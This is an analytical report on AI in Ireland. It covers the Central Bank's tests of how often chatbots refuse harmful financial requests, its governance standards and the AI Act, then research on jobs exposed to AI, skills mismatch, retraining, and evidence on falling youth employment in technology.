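| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| **Average of all 22** | **0.56** | **0.27** | **0.51** | **0.10** |

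A model that was safe in one category was often unsafe in another. Claude 3 Haiku refused almost every request to help with a scam but only about a tenth of the harmful requests about credit eligibility. The Bank called this brittleness. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are perhaps more worrying for a firm that buys AI, because the later of its two versions refused much less often in three of the four categories. A firm that tested the first version and then accepted an update could have lost much of the protection it thought it had.

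The scores are out of date. The Bank acknowledged that developers had already released newer versions of the models it tested, and by December 2026 the tested models were several generations old.

The test also covers only one kind of harm, a model helping with requests it should refuse. When a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, the request is legitimate but the answer may be unfair. A model could score a perfect 1 for refusals and still be biased against some applicants. The results support the Bank's practical conclusion that firms should test the safeguards of the systems they use, and that supervisors need robust tests too. The Bank admitted that methods for such testing in consumer protection were significantly underdeveloped compared with the technology.

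### What the Bank requires of firms

The Bank set four standards for firms that use AI. Suppose a lender wants a model to screen loan applications. It must first make sure AI suits the task (strategic alignment). It must decide who is responsible for the model, keep human oversight of its decisions and be able to explain them (accountability and explainability). Its controls must match the scale and sensitivity of the use, so a model that turns down borrowers needs more controls than one that summarises meetings (proportionate governance). Finally, it must meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act, including those on transparency (compliance).

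These standards are broad, and "proportionate" leaves a lot to the firm's judgement. The Central Bank of Ireland argued that many of the risks were not new and that existing rules already covered them. It wanted firms to manage AI as part of their ordinary risk management rather than separately. The approach suits a regulator that oversees such varied firms, but it gives them no fixed test of compliance.

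The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, adds stricter duties for "high-risk" uses. In finance these are mainly judging people's creditworthiness, scoring their credit, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. The Irish government designated the Bank as the market surveillance authority for high-risk uses in financial services. The Bank can therefore ask a Dublin insurer how it uses a model, but the EU's AI Office is the main supervisor of the companies that build the most advanced models.

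In February 2026, Ireland's legislation to implement the Act was still in progress, and the government was aiming for August. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk requirements until December 2027, as part of its plans to simplify the Act. The Bank supported these plans and noted that the delay would give firms longer to prepare. Existing financial rules would continue to apply in the meantime. They also matter for motor and home insurance, which the Bank did not include in its description of high-risk uses.

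Makhlouf returned to the question of responsibility at a book launch in Dublin on 8 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI*, he said bank directors need to know enough to judge what AI can offer and where it may fall short, and should be ready to challenge management. He argued that clearly defined individual roles help people accept responsibility and raise concerns, and called for clearer regulation with fewer overlapping requirements.

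The governor announced no new policy, but the remarks fit what the Bank's supervisors had found. A board can hardly challenge a trading model that nobody in the Irish company can explain. Clear roles may also make it easier for staff to report bad data.

### Job losses are not among the risks

The Central Bank of Ireland did not treat employment or job losses as a risk anywhere in the Outlook. Neither appears in the ten risk areas, the chapter on AI or the plans for each sector. The Outlook mentions staff mainly in discussing firms' need for enough people with the right skills. The Bank came closest to the subject when it said that sectors set to lose out from AI might experience volatility, but this was about the value of investments.

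The omission is understandable in a document about financial firms, but job losses can become a financial risk. Most people repay their mortgages out of their wages, so if AI put many borrowers out of work, lenders would have more unpaid loans. Under credit risk, the Bank named tariffs and cyber-attacks among the threats to borrowers, but not AI. That was a reasonable judgement with unemployment below 5 per cent and a horizon of only two years, though the Bank did not examine the connection between job losses and financial risk.

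A month later, the Bank's researchers studied AI's effect on workers. By November, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026), the Bank was warning about the risks of AI shares to Ireland, which relied heavily on big technology companies for jobs and taxes.

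## The March 2026 article: exposed jobs, scarce skills and barriers to changing occupation

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder focused on workers in their March article, whereas the Outlook left job losses aside. They found that at least 14 per cent of workers may hold jobs that are highly exposed to digital technology and unlikely to benefit from it. Employers who want AI skills are mostly in three sectors, and demand for highly skilled people exceeds the new supply from within Ireland. They also found that workers are less likely to change occupation when the new one needs very different digital skills.

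Barriers to changing occupation make both AI exposure and skill shortages more serious. If clerks could easily become engineers, AI's ability to do clerical work would matter much less, and employers short of engineers would have more people to hire.

### At least 14 per cent of workers

The 14 per cent covers only jobs that combine high exposure with little potential for augmentation. It would exclude roofers, because their exposure is low, and doctors, because AI is likely to support their work.

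The augmentation condition can exclude many people. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Quarterly Bulletin Q1 2025* (2025) cited staff research on professional services and on personal services such as education and healthcare, which were among the sectors most exposed to AI but also among those where it could complement workers. A count of everyone with high exposure would include many teachers and nurses who face fairly little risk.

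The 14 per cent figure covers digital automation as well as AI, because Yadav and McIndoe-Calder studied both. For example, software that matches invoices to payments by fixed rules can take over a clerk's task without AI. Robert Kelly attributed the whole figure to AI in his "one in seven" remark.

Average employment in 2025 was 2.818 million, so 14 per cent is about 395,000 people. Rounding alone could make this total about 14,000 too high or too low. The group is nearly three times as large as the 137,000 people who were unemployed. If one in ten of its members lost their jobs and did not find new ones, unemployment would rise from 4.7 to about 6 per cent of the labour force. This calculation illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

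The article qualifies its 14 per cent estimate with both "at least" and "may". "At least" means the true share could be higher, while "may" allows for the possibility that the classification of jobs could itself be wrong.

The 2024 study also classed 30 per cent of workers as being in jobs with high exposure to AI and little prospect of help from it. Applied to employment in 2025, that would be about 845,000 people, or 450,000 more than the March estimate. The two results are consistent, because the March estimate was "at least 14 per cent". The difference need not reflect any deep disagreement about AI.

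The size of the group at risk depends heavily on the cut-offs. Suppose exposure and potential for augmentation were unrelated in a workforce of 2.818 million. If the group included everyone with above-median exposure and below-median potential for augmentation, it would contain a quarter of workers, or about 700,000 people. If it included only workers in both the most exposed third and the third with the least potential for augmentation, it would shrink to a ninth, or about 310,000.

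In July 2026, The Irish Times' *Clerical and high-tech workers most at risk from AI growth, study finds* (2026) reported that around 110,000 jobs could be vulnerable to automation. That is about 4 per cent of employment in 2025, much lower than the March estimate of 14 per cent. The two figures could both be right, because a job can be highly exposed without a machine being likely to take it over completely. Treating the lower figure as an update of the higher one would therefore be a mistake.

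### Where employers want AI skills

Demand for AI skills has so far come mainly from ICT, finance and professional services, which together employ 20 per cent of the workforce, or roughly 560,000 people.

This demand does not make jobs in the three sectors secure. Finance and ICT are also the two sectors most exposed to AI by the 2024 study's measure. A bank can advertise for machine-learning engineers while employing fewer clerks to process loan applications, so strong demand for AI skills in finance is a poor guide to the prospects of most people who work there.

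Older data on job advertisements show which occupations employers had in mind. ETF (2025), the European Training Foundation, published slides with a breakdown of AI jobs advertised in Ireland in 2021, based on data from the job-market analysis company Lightcast:

| Occupation | Advertisements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICT professionals | 4,080 | 32.6% |
| Science and engineering professionals | 1,497 | 12.0% |
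| Business and administration professionals | 1,445 | 11.5% |
| Administrative and commercial managers | 939 | 7.5% |

Two-thirds of the advertisements were for people other than ICT professionals, but the largest groups were all professionals or managers. A secretary or shop assistant who wanted to move into AI work would have found few openings at a similar level. The data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and employers may now want AI skills in a wider range of jobs.

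Newer figures show rapid growth but differ on the share of advertisements involved. The Irish Times' *Irish job ads requiring AI-related skills jumped 60% last year, PwC says* (2026) reported that the accountancy firm PwC found that 2.3 per cent of postings mentioned AI skills in 2024. If that share rose by 60 per cent, it reached about 3.7 per cent in 2025. Hrynczuk's figure for November 2025 was 11 per cent, but it covered all advertisements that mentioned AI. Much of the gap may come from advertisements that mention AI when describing a company's products or plans but don't require applicants to know anything about it.

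Even on the higher count, almost nine in ten advertisements did not mention AI. Both this and later evidence about which firms use AI are compatible with the concentration that Yadav and McIndoe-Calder found. In August, The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026) covered a new skills report, which warned that the gap in AI uptake between large and small companies could lead to a two-speed economy.

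### A shortage of highly skilled people

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder found that demand for highly skilled workers exceeded "new domestic supply" in key fields such as ICT and engineering. Irish employers also hire from abroad, so a shortage of engineers from Irish colleges need not leave every one of those jobs unfilled. In the last quarter of 2025, the labour force was 68,800 larger than a year earlier. The Central Bank of Ireland attributed 44,000 of that increase to demographic change, which it linked to continued net immigration.

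Other Irish research is more reassuring. The Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) in Dublin compared likely demand for new entrants to jobs in AI, automation and blockchain with the likely number of university graduates. It used online vacancies and a workshop with employers, among other sources, and found that universities were meeting the demand for new graduates in the medium term.

The scope of the two studies probably explains part of the difference. ESRI looked at three specialised technologies, while the March article covers highly skilled workers in much broader fields. For example, universities could produce enough blockchain developers but too few electrical engineers.

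Forecasts of this kind can also go out of date quickly. ETF's method for forecasting blockchain jobs projected graduate numbers to 2026 by extending the 2015 to 2020 trend in a straight line. It estimated demand by combining the share of blockchain jobs in each occupation with employment forecasts for that occupation. This is a sensible way to plan courses when hiring changes slowly, but a forecast for AI jobs built the same way would have missed the surge in interest after 2022.

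The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs was also fairly optimistic. When it published a paper on AI and the labour market in 2026, it said Ireland had "a strong pipeline of AI related talent". Such a pipeline can include immigrants and people already in work, so there could still be a shortage of new Irish graduates. But the group's statement does suggest that a shortage of engineers is not the same as a shortage of AI specialists.

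The Bank's own economists blurred this distinction in the March Bulletin. Citing the article, they wrote that demand for AI-related skills was outstripping supply in sectors such as ICT and engineering, and that this could create opportunities for young people. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder's finding, as summarised in the article, was broader and concerned highly skilled workers in general.

### What "digital skills mismatch" means

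Yadav and McIndoe-Calder found that digital skills mismatch is a significant barrier to the kind of move that would let some of the 395,000 exposed workers fill the skilled jobs. Economists use "skills mismatch" for several different problems. McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond, in *How Useful is the Concept of Skills Mismatch?*, listed shortages of skilled workers, gaps in workers' skills, degrees in the wrong subject and obsolete skills, among others.

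Irish statistics on skills mismatch usually compare workers with the jobs they already have. According to the *Summer Skills Bulletin 2025*, 60 per cent of workers have skills that match their jobs well. Nearly 7 per cent lack some of the skills they need, compared with an OECD average of nearly 10 per cent. A larger share have skills that their jobs do not use.

For workers changing occupation, the relevant mismatch is between the skills of their current occupation and those of the new one. An accounts clerk may be fully qualified for her present job, and so count as well matched by the usual measure, but still lack most of the skills of a data analyst. The low share of under-skilled workers is therefore not evidence that Irish workers could easily change occupation.

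### How the researchers measured it

The fullest account of this barrier is in the companion technical paper that Yadav wrote with John McHale and Jefferson Galetti of the University of Galway. They used the Irish Labour Force Survey, a regular household survey, to see which workers had changed occupation. They combined this with ESCO, a European database of occupations and the skills they require, which supplied a "skill vector" for each occupation, a list of numbers with one for each skill.

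The researchers compared the vectors to measure how far apart two occupations are. They then used a combined gravity and matching model to estimate how this mismatch affects the number of workers who move between them.

The gravity model takes its name from Newton's law, in which two bodies attract each other more strongly if they are heavy and less strongly if they are far apart. Economists have long used the same idea for trade and migration between countries. For occupations, a simple version is:

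$$F_{ij} = k \, \frac{N_i^{a} \, N_j^{b}}{D_{ij}^{c}}$$

F is the number of workers who move from occupation i to occupation j, N is the number of people in each occupation, D is the distance between the two occupations' skills, and k is a constant that sets the overall level of movement. Researchers estimate a, b and c from data. Doubling the distance halves the number of moves if c is 1 and cuts it by three-quarters if c is 2.

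The equation has to include the size of each occupation because large occupations exchange more workers whatever their skills. Many people become sales assistants partly because there are so many of those jobs. Without an adjustment for size, a researcher could mistake this for evidence that sales work is similar to all other work.

In the matching model, a clerk moves to a new occupation only if she wants the job and an employer prefers her to the other applicants. Moves into an occupation therefore depend on how many places there are and who else wants them, as well as on the clerk's own skills.

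A small example with invented numbers shows how the gravity equation works. It scores three occupations from 0 to 5 on four skills, of which the first two are digital:

| | Accounts clerk | Sales assistant | Data analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets and databases | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Programming | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Numeracy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Dealing with customers | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Number of workers** | **40,000** | **90,000** | **10,000** |

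The clerk's skill vector is (3, 0, 3, 2). The simplest way to measure the distance between two occupations is to add up the differences in each skill. The differences between clerk and sales assistant are 2, 0, 1 and 2, so the distance is 5. Between clerk and data analyst they are 2, 4, 2 and 1, so the distance is 9. Digital skills account for 6 of those 9 points.

If a, b, c and k are all 1 and workers are counted in thousands, the equation predicts 40 × 90 ÷ 5 = 720 moves a year from clerk to sales assistant, but only 40 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 44, from clerk to data analyst.

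Suppose a course raises the clerks' scores to 5 for spreadsheets and 2 for programming. Their distance to data analyst falls from 9 to 5, and the predicted number of moves rises by about 80 per cent, from 44 to 80. The course also increases their distance to sales assistant from 5 to 9, so predicted moves to that job fall from 720 to 400. Data analyst is now the closer job, but predicted moves to sales assistant are still five times as high because there are nine times as many sales assistants as data analysts.

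### What the companion paper found

Yadav and colleagues found that greater skill mismatch significantly reduces movement between occupations. In statistical work, "significantly" normally means that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, not that the effect is large. The benefit of any training scheme would depend on the size of the effect.

Mismatch was a stronger constraint on moves between occupations that both use digital skills intensively. This may be because these jobs are specialised. A web designer and a network engineer, for example, know very different things, and neither could do the other's job after a short course. If specialisation is the reason, general courses in digital skills may help people less than training for a particular job would.

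The researchers also estimated how difficult it is, financially and otherwise, to move between individual pairs of occupations, and found that the difficulty varied a great deal. Occupations that were easier to enter were harder to leave, which created what they called bottlenecks.

The invented example can produce this pattern if we count only the skills that a worker lacks and ignore any that the new job does not need. The distance of 5 between clerk and sales assistant is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why one job is easier to enter than to leave. With the new count, a clerk who wants to become a data analyst is short by 8 points, while an analyst who wants to become a clerk is short by only 1. A sales assistant is 11 points short of the analyst's job, and an analyst is 3 points short of the sales assistant's.

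The analyst's job is therefore harder to get than the other two but easier to leave. This is one possible reason for the bottlenecks. Low pay could be another, because someone who struggles to pay the rent can hardly take six months off to study. Employers may also undervalue experience in easy-to-enter jobs.

Bottlenecks could make displacement by AI worse. People who lose a job need another quickly, and the easiest one to get may also be the hardest to leave. In the example, before any course, more than nine in ten of the clerks who move become sales assistants. A statistician would count all these moves as occupational mobility, even though some of the clerks would have exchanged a skilled job for a worse-paid one with fewer ways out.

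### Would retraining help people move?

Yadav and colleagues concluded that their findings highlight the importance of retraining, especially in digital skills. The data do not show whether retraining would help people change occupation, although it seems a natural response if a lack of skills keeps them where they are. The data record moves that workers made for all sorts of reasons, not what would have happened if the government had trained some of those workers and not others.

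In the March article's summary, higher mismatch is "associated with" a lower probability of moving, but in the technical paper it "significantly reduces" mobility, which is a causal claim. The weaker wording is safer because occupations that need different digital skills often differ in other ways too, such as pay, required qualifications, working hours and location. If clerks rarely become data analysts partly because analysts' jobs are in Dublin and require a degree, a programming course will remove only part of the barrier.

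Petterson, Pezone and Scognamiglio's survey of wider research on mismatch gives reasons to take these other barriers seriously. It discusses geographical constraints, the costs of hiring and firing, and financial barriers. The remedies it reviews include lower search costs and better information about jobs, which would help a clerk who has the right skills but hasn't heard of a vacancy more than a training course would.

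In *Moving on up* (2022), SOLAS, the state agency for further education and training, also counted about 336,000 people in Ireland, excluding students, who had third-level qualifications but worked in lower-skilled or mid-lower-skilled occupations in 2021. These occupations include receptionists, sales assistants and drivers. SOLAS saw this as a sign that such workers had scope to move into higher-skilled work.

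The figure also gives good reason to doubt that more qualifications alone would be enough, because these people had already completed the education and still not moved. This is not decisive evidence against retraining. Many of their qualifications may have been in subjects that employers did not want. A history degree, for example, does not close a gap in digital skills. Some people may also have preferred the job they had.

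Skills also depend on what people get to do at work. ESRI studied the gap between men and women in the use of digital skills and found that differences in the jobs they hold explain a somewhat larger share of the gap in Ireland than elsewhere in Europe. A substantial part remained unexplained, and ESRI called for more research into how employers organise work, allocate tasks and promote people. A woman who learns data analysis on a course may soon lose the skill if her manager gives all the analysis to someone else. A skill vector cannot capture this, because it assigns the same skills to everyone in an occupation.

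Retraining does not itself create jobs. The shortage of highly skilled workers in Ireland strengthens the case for it, since there seem to be jobs to move into, but most of the exposed workers are unlikely to become engineers. Job changes of every kind were also becoming less common. According to the March Bulletin, job churn, which counts hiring and departures, fell from 14.4 per cent of all jobs in 2022 to 12 per cent in 2025. Many of those job changes were probably within the same occupation, but a sudden loss of skills is unlikely to explain the fall, which the Bank attributed mainly to more cautious hiring.

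Workers who change occupation may move into jobs that are also at risk. The study behind the 110,000 figure found that high-tech workers were among the most at risk, along with clerical workers, so training clerks to write simple software could still leave them in an exposed occupation.

Skill differences between occupations also change as technology spreads. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, studied the spread of digital technology in the 2010s using online job postings, records linking workers to employers, and a gravity framework. Most occupations became more digital, but the skills they required became more alike for some pairs and less alike for others. As a result, mobility rose between some occupations and fell between others.

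Their work supports the Irish findings in one respect, because it links skill distance to mobility using different data. It also makes planning harder, because if AI takes over most routine programming, the gap in programming skills between a clerk and a data analyst may shrink without any training, while another gap opens up. Yadav and McIndoe-Calder recognised this problem in general terms, writing that their findings reflect current labour market conditions and that AI is developing quickly enough to justify further analysis.

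The best test would be to offer training to some exposed workers by lottery, then compare how many in each group changed occupation and what they earned afterwards. Without such evidence, retraining is unproven, but it is still a reasonable bet because skills are one of the few barriers a government can reduce fairly quickly, and digital skills can be useful to people who never change occupation.

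### What the authors ask for

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder's recommendation is narrow. They see a role for public policy in "targeting retraining supports towards the most exposed occupations and sectors", with the stated aim of helping the workforce adapt. "Supports" is the usual Irish term for public help such as courses and grants.

The recommendation is to help workers adapt to change, which may mean leaving a job that AI is making obsolete. Protecting workers from AI would usually mean keeping them in their present jobs, for example by making dismissals harder, or maintaining their income if they lose them. A 58-year-old who doesn't want to retrain might reasonably feel that the recommendation offers very little protection.

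Support targeted at occupations would also reach different people from support targeted at sectors. Secretaries, who are at risk according to the 2024 study, work in almost every part of the economy. A scheme for the financial sector would help a secretary in a bank but miss one in a hospital, and it would include senior bankers who need no public help. The technical paper's bottlenecks also suggest that people in jobs that are hard to leave may need more help than people in equally exposed jobs that are easier to leave.

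Kelly's message to the public was broader. He wanted the government's digital and AI strategy to help firms adopt AI and to build digital skills "across our workforce", and he said the economy would gain significantly if it did. Those aims are compatible with the article's, but money spent on general courses for people with secure jobs can't be spent on training a clerk whose job is at risk. If firms adopt AI faster, that clerk could also need the training sooner.

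## Has AI already cost young people jobs? The evidence from February to December 2026

Yadav and McIndoe-Calder studied which workers AI could affect and how easily they could change occupation. On 18 February 2026, the Department of Finance had published a note on gov.ie, *AI and the Irish labour market*, which examined whether AI had already begun to change who was in work. In its press release, the Department of Finance (2026) reported "emerging evidence" that AI might be starting to influence employment, particularly in highly digitised sectors and among younger workers.

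A month later, the Bank judged that AI was unlikely to be the main reason young people were finding it harder to get work. The Department and the Bank had counted different people, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

Some press coverage went further than either of them. Munis (2026), in *Entry-level tech and finance workers in Ireland are losing their jobs*, covered the note for Fortune under a headline that attributed the losses to AI. But the Department had found that the change came mainly through hiring, with firms taking on fewer juniors and largely keeping the staff they had.

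### How the Department looked for an effect

The Department used its 2024 scores for exposure and complementarity to sort whole sectors into high, medium and low risk. The high-risk sectors are those with the highest concentration of at-risk jobs, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*. Munis listed technology, financial services, insurance, real estate, law, accounting, defence and retail among them, and gave construction and healthcare as examples of low-risk sectors.

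Sorting by sector puts some workers in the wrong group. Hospital secretaries, for example, count as low-risk even though their jobs are exposed to AI. Such errors probably make any real effect of AI look smaller, because they put some exposed workers in the comparison group.

The employment figures below come from slides that Hrynczuk presented for the Department in May. He compared average employment in the year from April 2023 to March 2024 with the average two years later. Averaging over a full year removes seasonal swings, such as the summer rise in student jobs.

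| Employment growth over two years | All ages | Aged 15 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk sectors | 1.5% | −4.3% |
| Medium-risk sectors | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Low-risk sectors | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| **Whole economy** | **4.5%** | **2.4%** |

In the high-risk sectors, young people's employment grew 5.8 percentage points less than employment as a whole, while in the low-risk sectors it grew 0.2 points more. The difference between these gaps is a 6-point shortfall specific to young people in high-risk sectors. This is the best argument in the Department's favour, because a general slump in youth employment can't explain the shortfall. It would also have shown up in low-risk sectors such as construction and healthcare.

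If AI were steadily reducing demand for labour, growth should be fastest where the risk is lowest, but the medium-risk sectors grew fastest. The February note had shown the expected order. Reuters' *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, Ireland’s finance agency says* gave the note's figures as growth of about 4 per cent at high risk, 4.5 per cent at medium risk and 6.25 per cent at low risk, with a fall of 1 per cent among young people in the high-risk group.

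Moving the dates by a few months is unlikely to have changed the results this much. The Department may also have regrouped some sectors or averaged the data differently. In both versions the high-risk sectors grew most slowly and lost young workers, so those two findings look fairly robust, but the exact percentages don't.

The table implies that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of young workers were in high-risk sectors, so the group must extend well beyond software companies and banks. It includes retail, which employs many young people and whose hiring depends heavily on consumer spending. Some of the 4.3 per cent fall could therefore reflect a poor couple of years for shops rather than AI.

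### Fewer young people in technology

The sharpest change was in ICT. Hrynczuk set employment in the first quarter of 2023 at 100 for each age group and followed it to the first quarter of 2026:

| Age group in ICT | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 29 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 30 to 59 | 100 | 108.3 |
| Over 60 | 100 | 101.3 |
| **All ages** | **100** | **98.4** |

The sector was almost as large as before, but its number of young workers had fallen by more than a third. Under-30s' share of ICT workers must have fallen from about a fifth in early 2023 to about 13 per cent three years later for the four indices to be consistent.

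Most of this fall could have happened without any dismissals. If the young ICT workers of 2023 had been spread evenly over the ages from 22 to 29, those aged 27, 28 or 29 would have made up three-eighths of the group, and all of them would have turned 30 within three years. If nobody had left the sector and nobody under 30 had joined it in that time, the under-30 group would have shrunk by 37.5 per cent, exactly the fall in the table. The exact match is a coincidence, since people did join and leave, but the example shows how much the group can shrink through a lack of recruits.

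The same ageing would have raised the number of workers aged 30 to 59 by about 10 per cent, slightly more than the actual rise. Many workers in this group in 2026 had been in the younger group in 2023, so the changes in the two groups are not evidence that firms replaced junior staff with experienced staff.

In the note, as quoted by The Irish Times, the Department gave two reasons why AI would affect hiring first. Junior staff do more of the tasks that software can take over, while senior staff have more responsibility and need more judgement. It is also cheaper for a firm to stop recruiting than to make people redundant. Both reasons are sensible, but the second would apply equally to a firm cutting costs for any other purpose.

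In February, according to Reuters, the Department had put the fall among young technology workers at 20 per cent between 2023 and 2025. In November, the *National Social Monitor* (2026) from Social Justice Ireland, a group that campaigns on poverty and inequality, repeated a figure of over 30 per cent from the Department's April charts. All three figures come from one official series, with different end dates. The 37.5 per cent figure covers a longer period than the 20 per cent figure, so the difference between them does not show that the decline was speeding up, though it does show that there had been no recovery by early 2026.

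Figures for a single quarter are also noisy. Official figures on employment by age normally come from the Labour Force Survey, a household survey that includes relatively few young people from any one sector. A fall of more than a third is too large to dismiss as sampling error, though I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

The Department thought it was too early to attribute the changes to AI alone. Gizmodo reported that it believed the graduate recruitment cycle had probably played a part as well. Healy, in *AI is coming for young Irish people's jobs*, also mentioned headcount reductions as a possible cause.

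### What the job adverts can show

The Department used job postings on the recruitment site Indeed to show that AI was spreading quickly. According to The Irish Times, AI terms appeared in 4 per cent of Irish postings in November 2023 and in over 11 per cent in November 2025, about three times the share in the EU or the United States. The Department described this as a doubling in the first year and almost a doubling in the second. That would be a nearly fourfold rise, but a rise from 4 to 11 per cent is less than threefold, so either the figures are heavily rounded or the Department slightly overstated the growth.

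The comparison with other countries is probably sound. ThinkBusiness' *AI becomes mainstream in hiring in Ireland* covered Indeed's 2026 trends report, in which Ireland's 11 per cent was higher than the shares in the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Germany. Ireland has unusually many technology companies for its size, so it would lead this ranking even if each company advertised the same way there as in its offices abroad.

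The job adverts are weak evidence on whether AI has cost young people jobs, because an employer who mentions AI has not necessarily stopped hiring graduates. The figure does show that Irish employers were thinking about AI earlier than most, which makes an early effect on jobs plausible.

Demand for AI skills also does not guarantee more jobs overall. Healy cited an IMF finding that, five years after AI skills appeared in job postings, employment was 3.5 per cent lower in regions with more demand for those skills than elsewhere. These regions may also differ in other ways.

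### What the Bank found about hiring

The Central Bank of Ireland's evidence is in Box E of its March Bulletin, a short study of why the labour market was cooling. The study uses employers' payroll tax returns, which show when people start and leave jobs, and the Labour Force Survey, which shows how people move between work, unemployment and being outside the labour force, for example as students or retirees.

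The payroll returns show that hirings fell by 2.9 per cent in 2025, to an average of 306,000. Separations, meaning departures from a job for any reason, fell by 0.8 per cent to 291,000. The Bank inferred that firms were recruiting more cautiously and not laying people off on a large scale. The returns do not separate resignations from redundancies, so redundancies could have risen if resignations fell by more. But the share of workers who stayed in the same job also rose, to 89.4 per cent, and the simplest explanation is that both firms and workers were more cautious.

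The Bank and the Department both found that hiring had weakened and that existing staff had mostly kept their jobs, but they differ on where hiring weakened. The Bank found some of the largest declines in hiring, of about 4 per cent, in consumer-facing sectors such as retail and accommodation. People under 25 held 28.3 per cent of jobs in those two sectors, compared with 11.5 per cent of all jobs.

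This was the basis for the Bank's judgement on AI. Hotels that need fewer waiters have seldom replaced them with language models, so if young people were struggling because such employers had cut back, AI was unlikely to be the "most prominent reason to date". The Bank did not rule out AI as a smaller cause, or a larger one later, and it cited the Department's early evidence in a footnote without disputing it.

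The argument works well for accommodation and food, but less well for retail, which the Department put in its high-risk group. Shops have long been replacing cashiers with self-service tills, and now have AI for stock control and customer service. A fall of 4 per cent is also not much larger than the 2.9 per cent fall across the whole economy, so other sectors must have cut hiring as well.

The Bank has less evidence on the job-finding rate than its conclusion suggests. The rate, which is the share of unemployed people who are in work in the next quarter, was 31.8 per cent in 2025, the same as in 2024 but lower than in 2022. The share of unemployed people who left the labour force fell by 1.2 percentage points in 2025, and the share who stayed unemployed rose by the same amount. The figures cover only the first three quarters of 2025, and the published table has no breakdown by age.

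Movement from outside the labour force is a better sign of trouble for newcomers, because students start there. In 2025, 7.6 per cent of people outside the labour force moved into work each quarter, down from 8.1 per cent, while the share who moved into unemployment rose from 3.9 to 4.3 per cent. The group also includes pensioners and carers, so the measure is rough, but the figures are consistent with first jobs having become harder to find.

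### Who became unemployed

Unemployment rose by 14,100 people in 2025, and people aged 15 to 24 accounted for 30 per cent of the increase, or about 4,200. That is far more than their share of the workforce, though most of the increase was among people aged 25 or older.

More young people could be unemployed simply because there are more young people. To separate the two effects, the Central Bank of Ireland used a shift-share decomposition. If L is the number of people in the labour force in age group a, and u is that group's unemployment rate, the change in total unemployment splits into two parts:

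$$\Delta U = \sum_a u_a^{2024} \, \Delta L_a + \sum_a L_a^{2025} \, \Delta u_a$$

The first sum is how much unemployment would have changed if each group had changed in size but kept its 2024 unemployment rate. The second is the effect of the changed rates. For example, suppose an age group grows from 100,000 to 110,000 people while its unemployment rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The number of unemployed rises from 10,000 to 13,200. Growth at the old rate accounts for 1,000 of the increase, and the higher rate accounts for the other 2,200.

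In Ireland, changes in the size of the groups accounted for just over 2,300 of the additional unemployed. Higher unemployment rates, mostly among the young, accounted for about 11,800. Population growth alone therefore explains only about a sixth of the rise. It may also have contributed to the higher rates, because more school leavers and graduates have to compete for the same entry-level jobs. The Bank expected the population aged 15 to 24 to keep growing until 2031.

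The Bank offered three other reasons, none involving AI, why unemployment had risen most among the young. Young people work in sectors that depend on consumer spending. They also rely on openings created when more senior workers are promoted or resign, and job changes had become less common. Unemployment also rises every summer when students and recent graduates start looking for work.

### Why both findings can be right

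The Department counted everyone under 30, while the Bank's figures for the young stop at 24. The difference matters a good deal in technology, because a 27-year-old programmer is in the Department's group but not the Bank's. The Bank's group consists largely of school leavers and students with part-time jobs, and someone who finishes a four-year degree at 22 is in it for only two or three years after graduating.

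The Department and the Bank also measured different outcomes. If a computer science graduate fails to get a job at a software company and becomes a maths teacher, ICT has one fewer young worker than it would have had, but the graduate is not unemployed. A graduate who moves to Sydney is not counted in Ireland as either employed or unemployed. The Department could therefore find a large change in who works in technology while the Bank found little sign of it in the national unemployment figures.

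Scale is also part of the explanation. If ICT had, for illustration, 180,000 workers in early 2023, about 38,000 of them would have been under 30, and a 37.5 per cent fall in that group would be about 14,000 people over three years. That is a serious loss for new computing graduates, but it is only about one in 200 of all jobs in Ireland, and a modest change in hiring by shops, hotels and restaurants could easily outweigh it.

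The Department's evidence suggests that conditions had worsened for young people in the technology sector, while the Bank's suggests that most of the difficulty young people had in finding work came from outside that sector. Neither shows how much of the change in the sector was due to AI.

### The case for other causes

The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. A July 2023 note in the Department of Finance's *Economic Insights* (2021) series covers easing labour demand and the outlook for the ICT sector. ChatGPT was only eight months old by then, and few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Such a cutback would hit graduates first, as AI would, because it is easier to cancel a graduate intake than to dismiss staff.

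Higher interest rates could have had a similar effect. The ECB raised rates steeply from mid-2022 until September 2023, as did the US Federal Reserve, and investors became less willing to wait for young technology companies to make a profit. Companies with headquarters in California make many of the decisions about jobs in Dublin, so a slowdown in the American technology industry could reduce hiring in Ireland even while the Irish economy was doing well.

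The Department's comparison between sectors removes anything that affects all young people equally, but it can't remove a shock that hits the young in one sector. ICT may account for the whole result. If ICT employed a sixth of the young workers in the high-risk group and lost a quarter of them, youth employment in the group would fall by about 4 per cent, even if nothing had changed in banks, law firms or shops.

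The starting date may also make the fall look larger than it would if measured from 2019. Early 2023 was near the end of the hiring boom, when technology companies may have had an unusually large number of young staff.

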